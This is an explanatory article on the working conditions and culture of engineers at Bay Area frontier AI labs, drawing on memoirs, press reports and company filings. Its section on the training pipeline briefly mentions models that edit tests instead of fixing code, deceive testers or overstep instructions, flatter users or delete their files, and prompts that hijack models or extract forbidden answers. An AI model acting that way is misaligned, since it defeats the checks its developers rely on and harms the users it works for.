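# Working conditions and culture of engineers at frontier AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area

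## The companies, the jobs and the race

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. Most American frontier labs have their headquarters, or a large part of their technical staff, in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, Google DeepMind's Californian teams are in Mountain View, Meta is in Menlo Park and xAI is in Palo Alto. Many smaller startups have opened nearby, often building products on the large labs' models. Engineers and researchers at these companies write the software that trains, tests and runs systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is unclear how much power this work gives them. They may carry out tasks on a schedule set by executives and investors, but they may also have scarce skills that rival employers want, which would let them influence a company's decisions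 by threatening to leave.

### The companies

The two San Francisco labs have grown very fast. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which draws on the company's filing for a stock-market listing. At least four in five of its employees joined after 2024. *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), an organisation chart for the news site The Information, put OpenAI's headcount at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. That count may already be too low, since the company planned in March to reach 8,000 within the year, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026). Both companies' totals include sales staff, lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers.

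Google reports well over a hundred thousand employees and Meta tens of thousands, but these figures cover each whole company, so it is harder to tell how many people work in their AI groups. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is now also part of a larger company, Musk's rocket company SpaceX.

OpenAI's main campus is in Mission Bay, on San Francisco's eastern shore. *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the company added 115,000 square feet downtown in November 2026 for the devices it is developing with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. AI companies accounted for more than half of the city's office leasing that year. This concentration is useful to engineers because a new employer is often a few streets or a train ride away.

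### From plan to repair

Work on a large model starts months before the main training run, with experiments on small ones. A researcher with an idea, such as a different mix of code and prose in the training data, trains several small models with and without the change and compares how well each predicts text it has not seen. Prediction error tends to fall along a regular curve, called a scaling law, as models, data and computing power grow, so small runs help forecast whether the idea will work at full size. Much of the work at this stage comes from the engineer's own curiosity, but the supply of chips limits how many experiments can run. Every experiment takes computing time from another, and the research leads who divide that time decide in practice whose ideas get a serious trial.

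The next stage is pretraining, in which the model processes trillions of word fragments and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next fragment better. A run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. By this point leaders have fixed the design and the budget, and managers assign the tasks. One group gathers and filters data, another splits the model across machines, and another writes the code that chips use to exchange partial results. Once the run starts, urgent tasks arrive as alerts that a chip has failed, a network link has dropped, or the error has jumped when it should be falling. An engineer on call finds the cause, removes the faulty machine and restarts from the last saved copy, at any hour, because idle chips cost money.

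A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. During refinement, or post-training, engineers train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, and on tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Much of the labour goes into building these tasks and closing their loopholes, because a model that learns to edit the tests instead of fixing the code will score well but be useless. Managers typically give a team a target, such as better coding or fewer invented facts, and let the team decide most of how to reach it. The launch date is usually set by this point, and people schedule their work backward from it.

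Before a model is released, safety testers check it for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and ease of misuse. They ask it for help with weapons or hacking, and try to talk it out of its refusals. They also give it long tasks and watch whether it deceives them or oversteps its instructions. The company's written safety policy largely determines which tests they run, though individual testers also devise new ones. The launch date determines how long they have. Some checks can run on unfinished versions, but others need a nearly final model, so testers have less time if an earlier stage overruns and the launch date doesn't move.

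To release the model, engineers make it faster and cheaper to run, reserve chips for the expected traffic, and connect it to the app and to the API that other companies' software uses. They often open it to a small share of users first. Nearly all of these tasks are on a list that a product manager draws up to meet the launch date.

After launch, engineers start getting alerts again. Servers overload, users find prompts that get forbidden answers, or the model turns out to flatter people or delete their files. Engineers can rewrite the model's standing instructions, add a filter, retrain it or restore the old version. Planning for the next model has usually begun by then, often with some of the same people, so an engineer may work on an experiment in the morning and an outage at night.

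AI agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, now do a large part of this work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents Anthropic's employees directed interactively ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. Engineers there have moved from writing code towards assigning tasks and checking results, and their code submissions per person rose fivefold in six months, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an account of the research on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The agents also create work for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for a human reply caused 80% of the delays in agent sessions, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. These numbers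 should be read with caution because Anthropic sells the agents and an agent's running time is a poor measure of useful work.

### Who does what

Research scientists choose questions and design experiments, and often have doctorates. Research engineers build the systems that let those experiments run at full scale, and run many of the experiments themselves. Product engineers (often advertised as "software engineers") build the app, the programming interface and anything else customers use, and most of their work comes from product managers and users' complaints. "Safety staff" is a looser label that covers alignment researchers, who study how to make models behave as intended, as well as the people who test models before release and those who watch for misuse afterwards.

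These roles overlap. Several labs give scientists and engineers the same title, member of technical staff, and rank doesn't reliably show what someone does either. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI who reports directly to its chief executive, Sam Altman, spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo. The roles differ more clearly in how much of their daily work people choose. Scientists probably choose the most and product engineers the least. Safety researchers may pick their own topics freely but still depend on whoever has authority over the launch to act on what they find.

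Job advertisements show the range of jobs but little about the duties. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), which uses data from a job-tracking site, counted 749 openings across 33 teams at OpenAI on August 21, 2026. The ten oldest, all in San Francisco, included a post for a researcher in robustness and safety training, open for 3.2 years, and one for an alignment researcher, open for two years. These are weak evidence of a shortage of safety researchers or a lack of interest in hiring them, because the ten also included posts for software engineers for data and for power management, and a company can leave one advertisement up and hire many people through it.

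Hiring managers at Anthropic now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical expertise in a particular domain, Wilmers and colleagues found. Junior posts fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, even as the company tripled in size within a year. About a third of its machine-learning managers said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. The description of engineers as scarce experts may therefore fit senior staff better each year, while fewer beginners get the chance to become experts.

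### From research lab to product company

Researchers at the older labs, DeepMind and OpenAI, at first worked much as they would at a university. They published papers and had wide freedom over what to study. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do anything the brain can do. For years its best-known results were demonstrations, first a system that learned Atari games and then AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Musk, Altman and a group of researchers started OpenAI as a nonprofit in late 2015.

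Technology companies were paying large sums for AI researchers well before AI had a popular product. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs, recounts how Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two graduate students put themselves up for auction in 2012 after a breakthrough in image recognition. Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and the Chinese company Baidu all bid. Hinton and the students stopped the auction at $44 million, while offers were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google. DeepMind's founders then sold their company to Google for $650 million. Facebook had offered them a bigger payout, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept their demands for a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee the technology. Few employees have had this much bargaining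 power, and these were founders and a famous professor.

OpenAI needed money quickly when Musk left in 2018. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit and took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Dario Amodei, who led its work on large language models, thought the deal was making the lab more commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, and when that failed they left. In 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic, which later took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

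OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 completed the shift from research to products. About a year later, 100 million people were using it every week. Google rushed out a rival chatbot, Bard, and three months after ChatGPT's release Google's share price was down 11%. OpenAI also became less open. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data, citing competition as one reason. Engineers who had worked towards publishing papers now worked towards launching products, and customers noticed when the service went down.

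### What the companies compete for

In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI named three needs: computing power, distribution and capital. It announced $110 billion in new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing power, so the contests for money and for chips overlap. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. By November its valuation was $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

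According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Customers or further investors have to supply the difference, and they will do so only while its models keep up with the competition. This is one way the company's financial commitments affect engineers' working hours. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, compared with $3.2 billion on personnel, according to EconoTimes.

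The labs compete for both users and staff. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users and more than two million business customers. Card-payment data cited by Semafor suggested that it had been losing business customers to Anthropic earlier in the year. The labs also bid for one another's researchers, offering pay that few other employers can match.

The companies also want the standing to influence what regulators and rivals come to regard as responsible practice. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and describes a trust that can elect a majority of its directors. Employees will get a special class of shares with votes on a few limited matters. In Mowshowitz's reading, employees and founders together could overrule the trust, which would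 be an unusual formal power for staff, though they could not use it against the founders.

### Why a careful company would race

Executives who warn about the dangers of AI have a standard reason for building it quickly. They expect somebody to build very capable AI whether or not their company takes part, and they argue that a company worried about the risks does more good by leading than by staying out. In their view, governments and rivals pay attention to the companies with the best models, and safety researchers learn most by studying those models. Tom Lue of Google DeepMind, for example, argues that a careful developer must lead to have influence. DeepMind's founders already believed in 2010 that their understanding of the dangers put them in a unique position to protect the world. One of them, Mustafa Suleyman, said in Metz and colleagues' history that the goal was to reduce the harm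 from such technologies, "not to eliminate them or pause their development."

The labs' history gives reason to doubt this argument. Hassabis believed that independence was the best safeguard, but then sold to Google. Musk started OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and Amodei's group left OpenAI because it distrusted the company's commercial turn, so each attempt at a more careful lab added another competitor. The argument also has no stopping point, because falling behind always means losing influence. Its defenders can answer that if rivals would reach the same capabilities anyway, a company that drops out changes only who leads. Anthropic tells investors roughly the same thing. According to Mowshowitz, it will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its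 own AI research. The dispute depends on whether a careful leader restrains its rivals more than it spurs them on, which economists have tried to model formally.

Engineers who accept the argument see a late model as a setback for safety as well as sales, which gives them a moral reason to work late.

### 996

The industry's best-known shorthand for long hours is "996", a Chinese term for working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, or 72 hours. The schedule spread through China's technology companies until 2021, when the country's top court and labour ministry jointly declared it illegal as part of a wider campaign against inequality and the power of large technology firms (Nolan 2025, *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees to adopt China’s outlawed...*). By 2025 some American AI startups were asking applicants to accept similar hours, arguing in part that the United States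 had to keep ahead of China. Nolan's clearest example is the startup Rilla, which advertised for people excited about working some 70 hours a week and whose head of growth said that nearly all of its 80 staff kept a 996 schedule. However, Rilla's advertisement was for work in New York, and a founder's demands at a firm of 80 people are weak evidence about the hours at labs with thousands.

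## What engineers have written about their own work

The most direct evidence of how engineers spend their working hours is what some of them have written under their own names, usually in a blog post after leaving. Two of these accounts are long and detailed. Ivan Vendrov wrote about an unhappy period at Anthropic when the company was small, and Calvin French-Owen wrote about his year at OpenAI, and counts going there among the best moves of his life. Shorter accounts from xAI and Meta are mostly favourable.

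### A junior job at Anthropic

In October 2026 Vendrov published *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, which covers October 2022 to May 2023. About forty people then worked in the company's office in San Francisco's Financial District. Vendrov was still tired from running a startup and was leaning towards another offer, a two-month research contract with OpenAI's governance team, until one of Anthropic's co-founders took him aside after lunch. Vendrov said that the government would act on AI far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks he decided to join at that moment. A recruiter then asked him to pledge two-thirds of his equity in the company to charity, as all the co-founders had done. He couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer, and he agreed.

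Anthropic had told him he could help set its strategy for "beneficial deployment", meaning how to put its models to good use. By November he had learned that the leaders had already made most of the decisions. The company was pursuing uses he found boring, such as automating customer support, because it wanted revenue to help it raise more money, train bigger models and do more research. He also doubted that Anthropic's approach to alignment, training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, would keep working as models grew.

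Vendrov describes the leadership as very responsive to criticism and his colleagues as brilliant. He also knew he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he put his doubts aside. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but he couldn't win any of the arguments at work, so he concluded he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. The leaders listened to his criticism but didn't give him a say in the plan. Sociologists would recognise this as normative control, which is management through shared belief in a mission.

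Vendrov eventually told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work more hours so that he could do both what the company needed and what he cared about. "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like," Vendrov wrote in his journal.

Vendrov also slept badly. One night he lay awake at 2 a.m. over a Twitter (now X) post in which a stranger asked why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of a traumatised bureaucrat. Vendrov thought it was because companies and governments wanted to buy exactly that. He feared a world full of such characters and had no idea how to prevent it. He messaged the stranger, who couldn't sleep either, and they talked by phone. He was kept awake that night by worry about the product itself, so shorter hours alone might not have helped him much.

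Vendrov says he wrote very little down at the time, and that his account gives the gist of conversations rather than the exact words and changes some personal details. He calls it the experience of "one guy in a junior role" and says it leans towards emotionally intense moments, which he remembers best and can describe without violating the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he signed.

Vendrov wrote the memoir more than three years after the events, when he had become a critic of the company. In a companion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), he argues that Anthropic seeks power in any way that doesn't make it look like the villain, and he recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him there. These opinions have probably coloured his memories. The journal entries are better evidence because he wrote them at the time. His praise for the leaders' openness is also fairly credible,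 since it doesn't support his later argument.

### How projects start at OpenAI

French-Owen joined OpenAI in May 2024 after co-founding Segment, which sells tools for handling customer data. He left in June 2025 and published *Reflections on OpenAI* three weeks later, so his memories were much fresher than Vendrov's. He wrote it because he had seen a lot of noise about the company but few first-hand descriptions of its culture. He reports no quarrel behind his departure. He had found it hard to go from running his own company to being one of 3,000 employees, and he thought he might return for the work.

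When he arrived and asked about the next quarter's plan, colleagues told him there wasn't one, though there was by the time he left. Typically a handful of people started a project without asking permission, and others joined if it showed promise. The head of the Codex project told him to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". Managers often got research done by interesting a researcher in a problem rather than assigning it. Engineers had similar freedom over technical choices, because the team planning to do the work usually decided.

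French-Owen admired this system but described its drawbacks. Problems that people considered boring or already solved probably got no attention. Teams duplicated one another's work, and he saw at least half a dozen libraries for things like managing queues. The automated checks on the main body of code broke more often than he expected. A less confident newcomer might have found the lack of a plan disorienting.

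Teams also changed quickly. When the Codex group needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of ChatGPT, and two engineers arrived the next day. Nearly all communication took place on the company's Slack, where executives were active, and French-Owen received about ten emails in a year.

He couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, and OpenAI restricted access to some Slack workspaces and guarded its revenue and spending figures even more closely. Yet he regularly read news about the company in the press before anyone had announced it internally. Staff also watched X closely, and a friend of his joked that the company "runs on twitter vibes". If a post about OpenAI went viral, someone inside would probably read and consider it, which gave outsiders with a large audience some influence over what teams worked on.

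French-Owen saw many people working on safety at OpenAI, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks a model's instructions). Fewer worked on theoretical dangers such as AI systems seeking power. He thought OpenAI should publish much more of this research. He was a product engineer and didn't work on safety himself, so he is a better source on how OpenAI built its products than on how well it tested them.

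### The Codex sprint

Codex is a coding agent that works on a task while its user does something else. In November 2024 OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February employees had built several internal tools, including three or four Codex prototypes, and other companies' coding products were spreading fast. French-Owen came back early from paternity leave to help. A week later the company merged two teams, somewhat chaotically, and they began a sprint to release Codex. They launched the agent seven weeks after writing its first lines of code.

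The core team had about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two sales and marketing staff and a product manager, or roughly 17 people. They built the isolated environment where the agent runs code, adapted a model to edit files, connected the agent to users' code repositories and gave it internet access. French-Owen does not list safety testing among these tasks, perhaps because other teams did it.

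He worked until 11 p.m. or midnight on most nights, woke at 5:30 a.m. with a newborn and left for the office again at 7 a.m. He also worked most weekends. Five weekdays from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. add up to 80 hours before counting weekends, compared with 72 hours in a 996 week. This is an upper estimate, because he gives only clock times and the days must have included travel, meals and breaks. The schedule also lasted only seven weeks.

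The night before the launch, five people stayed up until 4 a.m. deploying the main server software, then returned for the announcement at 8 a.m. A fixed launch date can make a release less careful, and mistakes that night could have affected a very large number of users, though French-Owen reports none.

He called it probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade, and also a highlight of his career. He wrote that nobody ordered the long hours, and that the team needed little direction and pushed together because "every week counted". Within 53 days of the launch, Codex had produced 630,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to code), and he wasn't sure he had ever worked on anything with so much impact. He could keep these hours partly because someone else, whom he thanks by name, did most of the childcare.

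### Accounts from xAI and Meta

Toby Pohlen, a founding member of xAI, described the launch of Grok, the company's first chatbot, in a post quoted in *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026). At 1:30 a.m. on November 3, 2023, Elon Musk texted the staff group chat that they would have to go "extremely hardcore" for 36 hours. They had a partly refined model and a half-finished interface. They divided up the tasks, and the company announced Grok the following evening. Pohlen remembered "pure adrenaline" and some of the best fast engineering he had ever seen. That schedule would have left very little time to test the finished product.

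Other xAI engineers have posted about extreme shifts while still working there. Finviz's *Engineer Describes 19-Hour Workday at Elon Musk's xAI in Viral Post* quotes Giri Kuncoro, who closed a laptop at 5:30 a.m. after 19 hours and had "never felt more alive". Notebookcheck reports that Parsa Tajik wrote of working for 36 hours without sleep, nearly having "died" and being "super-energized". Its writer doubted that anyone could do demanding intellectual work in that state. These posts are poor evidence of normal hours. Kuncoro described the shift as the longest so far, and both engineers had reason to sound enthusiastic because they were writing on X, which Musk owns, about an employer who prizes long hours.

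In *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025), Soumith Chintala looks back on eleven years at Meta, almost eight of them spent leading PyTorch, the free software most AI researchers use to build and train models. Chintala wanted to make such tools accessible, and virtually every major AI company now uses PyTorch, as do classrooms from MIT to rural India. Leaving was one of the hardest things Chintala had ever done. Among these accounts, this is the best example of an engineer pursuing a personal aim at a large company for years, even though the results also helped Meta's rivals. However, Chintala was unusually senior, and about five of the years leading PyTorch came before ChatGPT and the race that followed.

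### Who chose the task

The engineers in these accounts had much more control over how to do their work than over its purpose or deadline. Pohlen and his colleagues divided up the tasks for Grok themselves, but Musk chose the goal and the 36-hour deadline. The Codex team designed its own product and needed little direction, but the company had already decided to launch a coding agent that year. Vendrov could argue about strategy with the people who set it, but still worked on the strategy they chose.

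Codex is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI set the goal, but its employees had built prototypes without asking permission, and these showed that the models were ready. French-Owen then gave up part of his leave to join in. He was following both the company's plan and his own wishes, so his long hours are weak evidence of whether he could have refused them. An account by a teammate who wanted to go home at six would be better evidence, but no such engineer has published one under their own name.

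Seniority explains some of the differences. Vendrov was junior, while French-Owen had founded a company and Chintala led a project that the whole field used. But seniority didn't always help in disputes about what the company should do. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner recounts lobbying senior people at Google, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, against the company's AI deal with the Pentagon, which Google signed anyway.

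The companies also seem to have valued these people most when they needed to win them over. When Vendrov had another offer, a co-founder invited him into his office for a friendly talk. A few months later, when Vendrov was unhappy with his projects, his manager told him to work longer. Vendrov could presumably still have threatened to leave, but by then he blamed himself for failing to win the arguments. Scarce skills give engineers bargaining power only if they are willing to use it, and those who believe in the mission may not be.

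### The limits of memoir as evidence

A memoir is good evidence of the order of events and the writer's reasoning. Vendrov's shows why a worried person joined a lab, why he doubted its plan and why he kept working on it. A record of his hours would not show these reasons. French-Owen's shows that OpenAI chose its goal before the Codex sprint began, and that employees had already built prototypes. Details that conflict with a writer's general opinion deserve extra weight, such as the critic's praise for his leaders and the admirer's complaints about broken checks.

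A memoir can't show how common its author's experience was. Vendrov was one of about forty people at a company that now has more than five thousand. French-Owen warns that there was no single OpenAI experience, since some teams sprinted constantly, others watched over long training runs and others kept a steady pace. The people who write are also a biased sample, because they tend to have blogs, strong feelings and free time, and most of them have left. Engineers who find the job tolerable and work reasonable hours have little reason to write about it.

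Leaving can also change how a person sees the job. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit around August 2026 after coming to doubt that the company made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes being surprised by how much these views of the company shifted over the next three months, during hundreds of conversations with people outside it. Those conversations may have corrected views that colleagues had reinforced, or Zarkesh may have taken on the views of a new circle. Either way, a memoir written after such a change is a less reliable record of what its author believed while in the job.

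Confidentiality agreements remove the evidence that would matter most for judging how carefully the labs work. Engineers can usually describe exhaustion, a manager's advice or a good launch, but they generally can't publish an internal test result, a disputed release decision or a plan for the next model. Vendrov says this affected his choice of material, and French-Owen promised his readers not to reveal trade secrets, so their silence about failed tests isn't evidence that tests went well. Wilkins reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) that staff at Google DeepMind's London office have objected to legally binding limits on what they may say about AI. Promises not to criticise a former employer further limit what engineers can publish.

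Sulaiman Khan Ghori, a member of technical staff at xAI, gave a candid podcast interview about the company in January 2026 and left shortly after it came out, according to Wayt and Holmes in *How xAI Plans to Automate White-Collar Workers*. Some observers guessed that the interview had broken confidentiality rules, but *xAI Engineer Departs Company Days After Viral Podcast Appearance Revealing Internal Insights* (2026) reports that neither Ghori nor xAI confirmed a reason and that Ghori's farewell was affectionate. The timing alone could still make colleagues more cautious about speaking. Anonymous interviews reduce the risk of speaking publicly, but they make it harder for readers to judge the speaker.

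Money is another reason for discretion. Employees' shares vest, or become their own, in stages over several years, and people who leave often keep what has vested, so they still lose money if the company does badly. French-Owen stayed for just over a year, long enough to keep some shares under common terms. Even a pledge like Vendrov's leaves a third of the shares with the employee, and someone who cares about the charities also wants the other two-thirds to be worth a lot. These interests grow as a company prepares to sell shares to the public. Vendrov's memoir appeared in the same week that Anthropic filed for its listing, which Mowshowitz covered in *AI #192* (2026). Any former colleagues who answered his call to complete the account would do so just as their own shares were about to become easier to sell.

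## What current and former staff have told reporters

Press investigations include engineers who would never publish a memoir under their own names, some of whom still work at the labs, though reports often identify them only by employer and rough job title. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian, the BBC, the Financial Times and New York Magazine published reports on the people who build and test AI models. These reports leave little doubt that some of these people work extremely long weeks, but they provide much weaker evidence about how many do, whether they could refuse, and how the work affects their health.

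### Hours at the large labs

On October 22, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs were regularly working 80 to 100 hours a week. The blogger JL reproduced the article, which covers Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Apple and OpenAI, in *AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks*. Its three named sources are Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, Madhavi Sewak, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, and Aparna Chennapragada, who runs part of Microsoft's AI product work. It describes the others only as "several top researchers" or as workers, and doesn't give a total. JL's text includes no company response to the claims about hours.

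A 100-hour week means working more than 14 hours a day, seven days a week. People worked longest while training a model or finishing a product, when even a 996 schedule was not enough. One startup executive joked about "0-0-2", meaning midnight to midnight with a two-hour break at the weekend. Sewak said everyone was working all the time and there was no "natural stopping point". She said nobody she knew took holidays or had time for friends, hobbies or the people they loved. Several researchers compared their circumstances to war, and many said the constant work had worn them down.

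The BBC's own investigation, published in August 2026, relied more on former employees and anonymous sources and described harsher conditions. According to a summary by the technology site TechSpot, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025. This person went in on Saturdays or Sundays to catch up or check that nothing had broken, and described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. Other employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that sprints could last for weeks. Some had worked more than 90 hours in seven days, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*. Neither company responded to the BBC's request for comment.

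The 70-hour figure is more informative than the 90-hour one because the speaker said it described most weeks. It is still one person's estimate, and someone who left after harsh reviews may remember the job as worse than it was. But it fits what French-Owen wrote about OpenAI in the same period. He worked longer than that during the Codex sprint and said other teams kept a steadier pace.

In 2026, however, OpenAI publicly encouraged other employers to try a four-day week without cutting pay, on the grounds that AI would soon speed up much of their work. The former employee told the BBC that OpenAI had not tried this itself, but the comparison is slightly unfair because this person left before OpenAI gave the advice. Neil Thompson, who studies innovation at MIT, doubted that companies would turn the time saved into free time, since "new work emerges".

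### Hours at startups

Startups seem to ask for long hours more openly than large labs do. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that some startups had written an expectation of more than 80 hours a week into employment contracts. Large labs mostly had no need to, because competition and curiosity kept their top people at work anyway. Orosz (2025) concluded in *The Pulse #142*, from a newsletter for software engineers, that weeks of 80 hours or more, including weekends, were becoming the norm across AI startups and would probably remain so during the AI boom.

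Arielle Pardes described this work culture in the Guardian in 2026, and Briefly's *12-hour days, no weekends* quotes several of her examples. One founder hadn't taken a weekend off in more than six months. A woman joked that she had given up her social life for a job at a prestigious AI company. Some employees had started taking off their shoes in the office because they were there at least 12 hours a day, six days a week. At one startup, the founders lived in a flat and worked there from 9 a.m. until as late as 3 a.m. They stopped only to sleep or order meals, and went outside only to smoke.

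A reporter chose these vivid cases, so they can't support a figure for startups in general. They also mix founders with employees, whose reasons for working differ. A founder may own a large part of the company and can change its plans, while an early employee working the same hours usually owns far less and follows the founders' plans. It would be useful to know whether the employees in the flat could have worked shorter days without losing their jobs.

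Not all startups work longer hours than the labs. The former OpenAI employee who spoke to the BBC had moved to another AI startup and was working about 50 to 60 hours a week there, except during sprints, which was at least 10 hours less than before. In this case, an experienced engineer could apparently escape the longest hours without leaving the field.

Executives at larger companies also encourage long hours, sometimes by example. Greg Brockman of OpenAI has spoken publicly about working 90 hours a week, according to InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло. Працівники ШІ-компаній працюють до 90 годин на тиждень* (2026). Andrew Feldman, who runs the chip company Cerebras, finds it strange that anyone expects to build something big in 38 hours a week. Ambitious employees can easily read an executive's example as a minimum, even though it isn't a rule.

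### Why peak weeks are not an average

The Wall Street Journal limited its claim about long hours to a "relatively small subset" of workers, mostly people trying to improve the core models or turn new abilities into products. These teams often kept working after many lower-paid colleagues had gone home, which suggests that many employees at the same companies worked shorter days.

Other outlets tend to drop this limit when they repeat the story. PYMNTS's headline, *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, presented the longest weeks of a minority as the norm. After the BBC investigation, InternetUA made an error in the other direction. It gave 50 to 60 hours as a usual load at OpenAI, but the BBC's source was describing a later job at a startup. Comparing such figures requires knowing whose week each one describes and whether a launch was approaching.

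A true report of peak hours can be far from the average. For example, an engineer who works 50 hours in an ordinary week and 90 hours a week during two four-week sprints averages about 56 hours over the year, but can honestly tell a reporter about 90-hour weeks. Similarly, if 200 of a company's 5,000 employees work 90 hours and everyone else works 50, the company average is below 52. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

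Prominent researchers also tend to have the most interesting problems, the largest shareholdings and the most credit to gain from a successful model, all of which affect their hours. Reporters look for them because readers know their names or their products. Sewak can describe the people around her well, but her "everyone" probably doesn't include engineers in less prominent jobs, such as maintaining Google's billing software.

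A low average for working hours across the company could still hide important peaks. If the few people who understand a new model best work the longest hours just before its release, they may be making some of the company's most consequential decisions while tired.

### Who gives the instructions

In December 2025, Robert Booth of the Guardian described commuters coding on a train through Silicon Valley while instructions from their bosses appeared on their screens. His account is good evidence that some people start work before they reach the office, and that some of their work comes in small tasks that someone else has chosen.

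Booth's scene can't support much more than that. An observer on a train can't tell how the task began, and the engineer may be getting a reminder about a job he or she proposed the day before. Software engineers at any company also have less choice about fixing bugs than about the rest of their work. A passenger who spends the journey thinking about which experiment to run next would look idle to a reporter. Booth's scene and French-Owen's account of OpenAI researchers starting projects without permission could therefore both be accurate.

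Research on large models is hard to direct in detail because its results are hard to predict. Batson told the Wall Street Journal that people often don't know what a training run will produce until it has finished, or what a model will do until they have tested it, and that some behaviour appears only after release. He compared the process to evolution rather than engineering. The unpredictability gives researchers considerable freedom over what to try, but it also makes their work hard to schedule, so managers can't easily promise them free weekends.

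The labs deal with some of this uncertainty by appointing "captains". Some captains watch a model's outputs closely for a short rotation, and others oversee a product's development for several weeks. A captain presumably gains temporary authority over colleagues' work but also has to be available when something goes wrong.

Access to leaders doesn't necessarily give employees influence over them. New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an October 2026 article. According to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, by the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026), staff described leaders who listened carefully and promised changes but didn't act. Vendrov had a similar experience at Anthropic when its office had only about forty people, so the companies' growth can't be the whole explanation. However, the magazine's interviewees had all left, and people who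 persuaded their employers had less reason to leave.

### Drafting at Meta

The clearest reports of forced transfers come from Meta. One current and one former employee told the BBC that the company had moved people onto AI teams with little warning, and that workers called this being "drafted". The former employee said people often had no real choice: "You can't say no – or if you do, you have to quit." According to Asia Business Daily, Meta made these transfers in 2026 as AI projects became urgent, regardless of some employees' preferences. A Meta spokesperson declined to comment.

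The drafted employees worked on AI systems for software engineering and other tasks, and on infrastructure for measuring how well models do jobs that people normally do. The former employee described teams of people "trying to replicate humans doing jobs" and saw no clear end to the work. Others said they worked late nights and weekends and felt on call even when they weren't working. Meta has reportedly softened its approach since then, but workers said it had already placed many people on AI projects.

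Two people's accounts can establish that the word "drafted" was in use, but not how many employees Meta moved or how many of them minded. One of the two still worked there and had something to lose, which makes the account more credible. Employers in most industries can reassign staff, and some engineers probably welcomed a transfer to the company's most important project. This case seems unusual because it combined short notice, work that people found objectionable and no way to decline except to resign.

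Meta also started monitoring employees' devices to gather material for training AI. Platformer argued in *The week that Meta employees became training data* that this brought the management methods of blue-collar work into jobs once defined by autonomy, judgment and trust. It expected other companies to follow, because they have already used most of the easily obtained human writing. If a company can use a record of an engineer's skilled work to build a replacement, collecting that data weakens the engineer's position, even though it doesn't by itself tell the engineer what to do.

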